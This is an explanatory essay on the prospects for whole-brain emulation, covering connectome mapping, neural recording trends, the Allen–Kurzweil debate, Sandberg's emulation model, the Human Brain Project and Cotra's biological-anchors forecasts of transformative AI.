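The maps finished so far are of small animals. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports on a connectome of about 160,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, published in Nature on 8 June 2026. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fly's central nervous system. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, it is the largest finished map by number of neurons. The project took a decade, and Januszewski and Jain say mapping a fly brain still requires years of human checking.

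The zebrafish map is unfinished. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026, but on 3 September of that year Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. Google had by then released a preliminary dataset that combines the fish's wiring with its activity. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, or over $140 for each recorded neuron, but the total includes the recordings and hundreds of failed attempts.

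The US National Institutes of Health began a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023. Schons gives its goals for the mouse as scanning about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028 and building the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram, though not the diagram itself, by 2033. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still listed mapping a portion of the mouse brain as work in progress. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a British project that also plans to move from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse.

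The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 139,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 4.3 years. At that pace, it would reach the size of a mouse brain in the early 2060s. Payne forecasts a map of that size at the end of 2029. The new tools are a reason to expect faster progress, but a mouse map by 2030 would require a sharp break from the trend.

### Recording more neurons, more often

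Researchers record single neurons in two main ways. Electrodes detect individual spikes to the millisecond, but each probe damages tissue and usually samples no more than a few thousand cells. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when calcium enters them during activity. A microscope can then follow up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it misses many individual spikes because calcium changes more slowly than voltage. Voltage imaging, a newer method, is fast enough to show spikes and has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish, though only for short periods.

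In 2011 Stevenson and Kording estimated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, citing their work and later updates, puts the doubling time at about five years. Neuron counts alone can mislead, because sampling each cell once a second reveals much less than sampling it 200 times a second. The report therefore multiplies the number of neurons by the samples taken per second, capping the rate at 200. By this measure, recording has improved about 100-fold since 2008, doubling about every 2.6 years.

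Schons uses the same multiplication to compare today's recordings with a whole brain, but the powers of ten he gives do not match his inputs. He multiplies a million cells by 20 samples a second and gets 10⁶, when the answer is 2 × 10⁷. His powers of ten for the mouse and human brains are also ten times too low. The table gives the products.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Data points per second |
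|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Best imaging today, at Schons's sampling rate | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| Best imaging today, at 1 sample per second | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

The third row uses the *State of Brain Emulation Report*'s sampling rate for recordings of a million cells, about once a second. At that rate, the gain since the 1980s is 1,000-fold, which matches Schons's figure. At 20 samples a second, it would be 20,000-fold. The lower rate also fits the long-run trend better. Zanichelli and colleagues say data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and a 1,000-fold gain over 40 years is 5.6-fold per decade.

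Recording tools now capture a million data points per second, and must improve 14,000-fold to cover a mouse brain and 17-million-fold to cover a human brain. Covering a mouse brain would take about 35 years at the pace since 2008, or about 60 at the pace since the 1980s. These estimates may be too optimistic, because some of the obstacles are physical. Light cannot reach most of a mouse's brain, and enough electrodes to reach every neuron would destroy the tissue. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that recording every neuron in a human brain will remain permanently out of reach.

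A smaller brain isn't always easier to record. Researchers have recorded from about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, but only about half of a worm's neurons. A crawling worm bends its whole body and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells and spikes.

### Are these tools improving as fast as AI?

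Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in September 2025 that the computation used to train the leading AI models was growing about fivefold a year. The table shows this rate alongside the trends for brain mapping and recording.

| Trend | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per mapped neuron, worm (1986) to zebrafish (2025) | −12% | 5.3 years |
| Neurons recorded at once, since the 1950s | +15% | 5 years |
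| Recording data rate, since the 1980s | +17% | 4.3 years |
| Recording data rate, since 2008 | +31% | 2.6 years |
| Computation for training leading AI models | +400% | 5 months |

The cost of mapping a neuron halves about every five years, while training computation grows about 3,000-fold in the same time. But the mapping trend is a line between two very different projects. In the 1980s researchers traced the worm's neurons by hand, combining images from several animals, while the zebrafish project used software to trace one animal. The early cost figures are also estimates made long afterwards.

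The amount of imaging needed per neuron also varies between species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so each mouse neuron comes with about 20 times as much tissue to image. If imaging became 20 times cheaper per cubic millimetre, a mouse neuron would cost as much to image as a fly neuron does now, and a graph of cost per neuron comparing the two would show no progress.

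The costs are also hard to compare, because the worm and zebrafish figures cover the whole pipeline while the $1,000 for a mouse neuron covers only proofreading. A better record would follow one stage in one species, such as the hours needed to proofread a pyramidal cell from the mouse cortex. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that nobody can yet draw a reliable trend line for proofreading, because published methods differ in image quality, computing power and how much of each neuron they reconstruct.

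The AI figure partly reflects companies' rising spending on training computation, whereas cost per neuron is a price. The price of computing is a closer comparison. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 21 months, so brain mapping has improved about a third as fast as computing. That gap is much smaller than the one between five years and five months.

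## Which holds brain emulation back more, discovery or engineering?

Cheaper maps and faster computers will not produce a brain emulation if nobody knows how to turn a map into a working model. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Kurzweil had forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. Allen and Greaves thought the science it required would take much longer. Allen had a close view of that science because he had founded the Allen Institute's brain research centre in 2003.

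### The complexity brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves' argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, engineers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or invent something equivalent from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045.

Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake, meaning that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to keep extending their theories. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors. They believed that evolution and experience had refined every circuit in the brain individually, so understanding one would not explain the next. But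 they expected the complexity to run out eventually, because the brain is finite, according to an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

They also denied that copying a brain would avoid the problem. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together. Cannon (2011) disagreed in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

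A week after the article appeared, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay of his and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. His fuller answer, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints at length, compares technological progress to a gas. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go, but the pressure of the whole gas is highly predictable. He argued that individual projects are likewise unpredictable, while the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth curves. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers find another.

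Developments since 2011 support Kurzweil's view of tools. Recording capacity has grown fairly steadily, and expansion microscopy arrived in 2015 as an alternative to electron microscopes. But his comparison works only for things that can be measured, such as neurons recorded or calculations per dollar. Understanding has no such measure, which also weakens Allen and Greaves's case for a complexity brake. AI Impacts points out that they gave no rates of progress, so even if brain science is slow and has far to go, it doesn't follow that it will miss a particular date.

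The worm fits their description well, because biologists who already had its wiring went on to find hundreds of chemical signalling routes outside it. The fly fits Cannon's better, because Shiu's model predicted many responses from a wiring map and one fitted number. But the model uses neuron equations that took decades of physiology to develop, so building it still required understanding the brain's parts, if not the whole.

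The premise that useful AI software requires a deep understanding of human cognition has fared worst. Engineers have since built language models without a detailed theory of how people think, and according to Schons, these models have overtaken people at many cognitive tasks.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil's most specific objection was that the brain's circuits cannot all be unique. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which occupy about 750 million bytes at two bits each. Kurzweil estimated that removing repetition leaves tens of millions of bytes of design information. A list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 450 trillion bytes, since specifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, including about a billion similar pattern recognisers in the cortex.

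The biologist PZ Myers had already rejected an earlier version of this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He compared the genome to a seed that starts a process. Later interactions add information, so the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result.

Evidence from worms supports Myers on this point. Laboratory worms are almost identical genetically, yet two of them can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections. An emulation of an individual must include what chance and experience added, which the genome does not contain. A short description can also be very hard to use. Scientists have had a nearly complete sequence of the human genome since 2003, but nobody can calculate a brain from it.

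Still, Kurzweil was right that brains contain repeated structure. The teams that mapped the fly's brain sorted its 139,255 neurons into about 8,400 types, an average of about 17 per type. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system worked even though it gave all neurons of a type the same electrical properties. The human brain may be less regular than Kurzweil suggested, since one of his examples was the cerebellum, whose circuitry is unusually uniform. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns against judging the rest of the brain by it.

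So the genome argument is a reason to expect fewer scientific problems than there are neurons, but it is much weaker evidence of how long each problem will take to solve.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine discovery and engineering in one forecast. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times, each time with random values for the uncertain inputs, to produce a range of outcomes. In Sandberg's model, a human emulation arrives once there is affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

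| Input | How the model draws it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, typically within one level of it on the 2008 roadmap's scale |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with equal chances for each tenfold range |
| Price of computing | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data |
| Start of large-scale research | Any time in the next 30 years, with equal chances |
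| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to develop the neuroscience | A wider spread from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The level of detail determines how many operations per second the emulation needs. Dividing that number by the budget gives the computing power each dollar must buy, and the curve gives the year when a dollar will buy that much. The model then takes the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

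Suppose one draw selects detailed electrical behaviour, which the 2008 roadmap estimates would require 10²² FLOP/s, and a budget of $100 million. Each dollar must then buy 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A $2,000 graphics card provided about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 2025, so performance per dollar must increase 2,000-fold, or double about 11 times. At 21 months per doubling (a simpler assumption than Sandberg's curve), that takes 19 years.

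| Component | Calculation | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2025 + 19 years | 2044 |
| Scanning | Research starts in 2026 and takes 14 years | 2040 |
| Neuroscience | Research starts in 2026 and takes 35 years | 2061 |
| Emulation | Latest of the three | 2061 |

Neither free computers nor a perfect scanner tomorrow would change this result. If the neuroscience took only 10 years, it would be ready in 2036, but emulation would still have to wait for hardware until 2044, so finishing the neuroscience even sooner would not change the date.

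Sandberg simulated the arrival of brain emulation 100,000 times. The median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. If those runs count as failures, the model gives a 40% chance of an emulation by 2064 and reaches 50% only in the early 2070s.

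Sandberg also tried different assumptions about the price of computing, using an older dataset by the economist William Nordhaus and an exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing assumption | Runs that never succeed | Median date if successful | Middle half of dates | Most often last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-curve | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware |
| Nordhaus data, S-curve | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience |
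| Exponential curve | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Hardware |

The exponential curve gives later dates because it follows the slower long-run trend rather than the faster progress after 2000. The Nordhaus version gives the earliest median but is in one sense the most pessimistic, since more than half of its runs fail. It puts the overall chance of an emulation by 2059 at only about 25%.

The computing forecast changed Sandberg's result more than any other input he varied, by as much as 56 years. He reported no similar test for neuroscience, so his results don't show that hardware matters more than neuroscience. He considered the neuroscience input the hardest to estimate, because researchers won't know which past projects resemble theirs until they have solved much of the problem. He also described his results as largely a combination of his own guesses.

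Hardware now looks like less of an obstacle to simple emulations, since today's largest computers are fast enough for them. But memory is a harder limit than speed for these emulations, and Sandberg left it out of his dates because he expected computers to have enough memory years before they had enough processing power. His dates also ignore energy use, although most of his emulations would use far more power than a brain and some would need more electricity than the world produces.

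If the neuroscience is ready last, progress may look slow until shortly before it succeeds. Hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first successful project might be able to run many emulations at once. If the hardware is ready last, researchers will emulate smaller animals first, which gives much more warning.

### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that a human brain could be built in ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with Markram among its leaders. Its planned funding was roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025).

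Markram planned to build the model from whatever data existed and fill the gaps with rules inferred from measured cells. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Measuring every connection in that tissue was impractical, so the team predicted most of the wiring from the shapes and positions of the neurons.

In July 2014 more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising how the Human Brain Project was run and its narrow scope, after its leaders had cut research on cognition from the core programme. They threatened to boycott the project if the Commission did not act, and hundreds more scientists signed later. That September the neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent argued in Nature that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in managing databases and designing computers.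 A mediation committee endorsed much of the criticism in 2015, and Markram and his two fellow directors lost control of the project.

When the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and models, but no working copy of a human or mouse brain. It had also supported brain-inspired computers in Manchester and Heidelberg. Researchers had used its methods to model the brains of individual people with epilepsy, and a French clinical trial was testing whether such models help surgeons decide where to operate.

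Defenders of the project say it should be judged by its aims after 2015, when shared tools and infrastructure replaced a simulated human brain as the main goal. Markram had also argued that building a model was a way to make discoveries, because it shows researchers which measurements are missing. He had a point, since even a failed simulation can reveal a gap in the data, but a team can find such gaps by simulating a small circuit, without promising a human brain within a decade.

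Because the project changed its goals, it never fully tested the approach of building a brain before understanding it. The Fudan simulation is better evidence. It reached the scale Markram wanted about five years after his deadline, but its wiring was largely guessed and it did not behave like a person's brain. More computing power in 2019 would therefore not have been enough for the original plan to succeed.

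The State of Brain Emulation Report's website argues that conditions have changed since 2005, when it says no computational model of a worm existed. The claim about the worm is wrong, because the Hiroshima group had released a model in 2004, but researchers do now have complete insect connectomes and much richer recordings, which Markram lacked.

### Learning from small animals

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that models are "severely data-constrained". Researchers rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal, and even then the map usually lacks molecular labels. Recordings of spontaneous activity are often not enough, because many models can fit them. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. Experimenters can test whether A drives B by activating A alone and watching B.

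The report therefore recommends collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies. Modellers could then add or remove a biological detail, such as gap junctions, and check whether predictions improve. If a detail makes no difference to any prediction in these animals, modellers might be able to leave it out of a mouse model. Engineers would build the instruments and data pipelines, and scientists would use the results to find out what an emulation must contain.

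*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes a programme of this kind for the worm. Researchers would stimulate and record the whole nervous system, then enlarge the same worm's tissue to map its wiring and molecules. To test the resulting model, they could disable an ion channel in it and compare its behaviour with that of a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel.

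Boyden and Körding partly agree with Allen and Greaves about the past. They write that major discoveries in neuroscience did not make the next advance exponentially easier, unlike the discoveries that led from quantum mechanics to the microchip. They attribute this to a lack of basic measurements rather than to the brain's complexity alone. Engineers could design chips from the bottom up because they knew how transistors behave, but biologists have not measured most of the properties of neurons.

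This diagnosis is more hopeful than the complexity brake, because measurements can be planned and paid for. Measuring the parts has also worked on a small scale. Boyden and Körding cite the squid's giant nerve fibre and the crab's stomach circuit, where it revealed principles that apply widely. No one knows whether it will work for a whole nervous system.

The plan also depends on whether findings in small animals hold in large ones. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes looking for rules that predict a neuron's function from its structure and molecules, then applying them to mammals, whose brains researchers cannot record in full. Boyden and Körding note that work on sea slugs and crabs showed how enzymes regulate synaptic strength and how circuits keep themselves stable, and that both findings held in mammals. But an emulation also needs the right numbers, and a rule that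 predicts synaptic strength in a fish may be wrong by a constant factor in a mouse. To make the fly model work, Asis had to multiply one set of its connections by eight.

Engineering and organisation now seem to hold back emulation of worms, flies and young fish more than discovery does, since researchers can already describe the experiments they need. Discovery is the bigger obstacle for mice and humans. Even with a complete human connectome, researchers would still have to infer how each neuron behaves, and nobody has yet solved that problem for a fly.

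### Who pays, and who does the work?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for "basic neuroscience" over the past 20 years at roughly $0.5 billion a year, about 1% of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). This cannot cover basic neuroscience in the usual sense, because the BRAIN Initiative, only one of the NIH's neuroscience programmes, received $680 million in the 2023 financial year. The figure more likely counts work close to brain emulation, such as connectomics, large-scale recording and brain modelling. It would come to $100,000 per person each year for 5,000 people, which is a plausible cost for a researcher,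 or $1 million for 500. This reading is only an inference, and the figure is not a sound estimate of what the world spends on neuroscience.

Funding may also become less reliable. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) reports that better tools and larger datasets are rapidly changing the field, but that policy changes and funding cuts in the United States threaten research and training.

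The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* argues that start-ups and focused research organisations may be better suited than university laboratories to the large, coordinated parts of the work. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit set up to build a particular tool or dataset, with a full-time team, a fixed budget and a limited lifetime, usually about five years. E11 Bio, which develops the neuron barcodes, is one.

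The case for them is based on incentives. University laboratories depend on students and postdoctoral researchers who need their own publications, so few of these researchers can spend years making a microscope pipeline reliable. A company could hire engineers to do it, but would struggle to profit from a public map of a fish brain.

The evidence is mixed. Salaried teams at the Allen Institute and Janelia have produced some of the largest brain datasets, but both are permanent institutes. Janelia researchers also took the images for the 139,255-neuron fly map, but a consortium led from Princeton University coordinated proofreading across more than 100 laboratories, with help from volunteers. So academic groups can finish a large engineering job if they share tools and divide the work. The report is also not neutral. Its acknowledgements include thanks to Payne of E11 Bio and Adam Marblestone,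 who co-founded Convergent Research, the nonprofit that launched E11 Bio.

The Human Brain Project shows that money and central coordination are not enough. It spread its funding across more than 100 institutions and had many goals, whereas a focused research organisation has one team and one product. A focused organisation suits a job such as recording and mapping the same 100 worms, because the team can define success before it starts. It is less suited to finding out which biological details matter, because that may require experiments nobody has thought of yet.

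## Can the brain's computation be used to date human-level AI?

Some forecasters use a number from biology, such as the amount of computation a brain performs in a lifetime, to guess how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. They call such a number a biological anchor. They borrow only the number because engineers can train an AI without copying a brain.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's (2020) draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra defines as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. TAI differs slightly from human-level AI, since a system could match people at most tasks and still raise growth by much less if businesses were slow to adopt it. But Cotra expects that a single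 model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to have such an effect.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated when a company could pay for it, as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) reports that her best-guess inputs gave a 46% chance by 2050. Her own overall median was also 2050, which she brought forward to 2040 in August 2022. A review of the original report, *Biological Anchors*, gives slightly different figures for the model: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

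### Six anchors

Cotra considered six anchors and gave each a weight, which is her probability that it points to roughly the right amount of computation.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Median FLOP to train, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
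| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
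| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra's original report has six anchors, but later summaries give different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar count four because they treat the three neural-network anchors as one. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, lists five and gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times higher than Cotra's.

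The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight and share one calculation:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses for each second of its experience. Cotra sets it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for designs less refined than the brain's. P is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She puts it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of examples the model must learn from. In a worked example she uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ examples for a model of this size.

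H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience a trainer needs to see to tell whether one version of the model is better than another. The trainer can tell at once if the task is predicting the next word of a text, but may need years if the task is running a company. Cotra's three anchors have median horizons of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about one year.

With a horizon of 9 hours, or 32,000 seconds, these values give 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra drew every input from a wide range instead of a single value, and her median for this anchor is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

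Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. One reason to expect a long horizon is that AI systems need far more practice than people. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, whereas professional players train for a few. Cotra suspected that people learn quickly because evolution selected for it over generations that lasted months or years, so a trainer might need similarly long trials to select for it in a machine. But she also suggested that a model could get around this by imitating experts, learning from people's immediate reactions, or chaining together short steps of reasoning. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected such methods to shorten the naive estimate of a year or more, though probably not all the way to seconds.

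The genome anchor has a long horizon but far fewer parameters, 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte of the human genome. Like Kurzweil's argument about the brain's complexity, it relies on the fact that a short genome is enough to produce a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network this compact. She also pointed out that if this anchor were right, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, and nobody had done it.

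For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. At 10,000 FLOP/s each, together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

An energy calculation supports a similar figure. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates how much energy the Earth has received from the Sun and how much computation that energy could have powered. The total is at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a whole human body. The paper is a draft, but it suggests that 10⁴¹ FLOP is slightly too high.

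Another objection would raise the figure, because an engineer who repeated evolution would also have to simulate the world in which it tested animals. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* makes this objection and quotes Cotra's answer that a world made of text, code, images or video takes very little computation compared with a large model. She thought such a world would probably be enough, but was not confident.

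### A lifetime of brain computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Cotra assumes that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. His full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 lifetimes of brain computation on the central estimate. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. That exceeds even a lifetime of computation at the top of Carlsmith's range.

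So a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce transformative AI with the methods of 2023. Cotra never expected it to be, and set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher than the raw sum, at 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI systems need much more data than people. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. A baby may also inherit knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like, that a new network has to learn from scratch.

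Cotra then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used. The largest training run in 2019 was AlphaStar's, which used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would have trained it already. She applied the same argument less strongly to larger amounts, up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

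Better algorithms since 2020 have reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Over five years this compounds to about 240-fold, so matching Grok 4's training with 2020 algorithms would have taken roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. This is ten times the lifetime anchor's adjusted median, and no model has yet made the world economy grow ten times as fast. This is evidence against the anchor, but not decisive, because Cotra spread its probability over many powers of ten above the median.

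Passing 10²⁴ also doesn't mean that a model has learned as much as an adult, because a brain and a training program may get very different results from the same amount of computation. Brain comparisons could still be useful, since a program might need a fixed multiple of the brain's total. But nobody knows what that multiple is, and Cotra called her own choice of a thousand "somewhat arbitrary".

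### When could someone afford it?

Cotra needed three more forecasts to turn FLOP into dates. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion by 2040, after which spending would level off at 1% of the largest national economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

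The table follows a simplified version of her model. It starts from her figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every three years. The last column is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| Year | Cost of largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP in the run | Effective compute, in 2020 FLOP |
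|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $100 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³² |
| 2050 | $500 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁵ |

By 2040 effective compute has passed the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and by 2050 it has also passed those of the genome and medium-horizon anchors. These four anchors have 65% of the weight, but the full model's probability for 2050 is lower, at 46%, because reaching an anchor's median gives only a 50% chance that the computation is enough if that anchor is right.

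The figure for 2025, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, turned out to be very accurate, since it is close to Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Some of this was luck, because Cotra's original forecast contained two errors in opposite directions. In 2022 she raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, and she came to think a $1 billion training run by then was less likely.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that showed how much these assumptions matter. It included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, and about 30 of them answered questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar then put the median answers into her model and left her anchors unchanged.

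| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Median date for affordable TAI | 2050 | about 2090 |

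The date moved by 40 years although the estimates of what training requires stayed the same. Spending made the biggest difference, and the superforecasters were too cautious about it. By 2023, Epoch's data showed that a training run had already cost more than $35 million.

The superforecasters did not believe the model's output, which implied a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They gave 13% for AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform society to a similar degree. TAI in that survey required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, so many of them may have expected very capable AI to have a smaller effect on growth.

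### How growth drives the date

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10²³ FLOP and human-level AI needs 10³⁴, near the middle of Cotra's anchors. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹. If it grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 11 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10¹¹-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|
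| 2.5-fold | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |
| 12-fold | 10 | 2030 |

The two middle rates come from Alexander's retrospective, which relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared the forecasts with figures from Epoch AI and with projections of what AI companies plan to do. Alexander concludes that earlier forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The other two rates come from *Takeoff speeds update*, which puts Epoch's trends into a later forecasting model and compares them with that model's original settings. The two sources differ more on the expected growth rate than on the actual one.

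Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. Moving from the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ FLOP to the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸ adds nearly 13 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, but less than seven if it is 10.7-fold.

Neither rate can continue for very long. Alexander attributes a factor of 3.6 in the 10.7-fold annual growth to the computation used in the largest training runs. Six more years of 3.6-fold growth after 2025 would make the largest run about 2,200 times bigger, while at the long-run price trend a dollar would buy only 11 times as much computing. A run that cost $500 million in 2025 would then cost about $100 billion in 2031, the amount Cotra expected companies to spend on a run in 2040. A date around 2030 therefore depends on investors' willingness to fund such runs as well as on engineering progress.

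### Davidson's revision

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a version of Cotra's model that adds feedback from AI to AI research. As AI systems take over some research and development tasks, hardware and algorithms improve faster, so developers can train systems that take over more. According to Alexander, this moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

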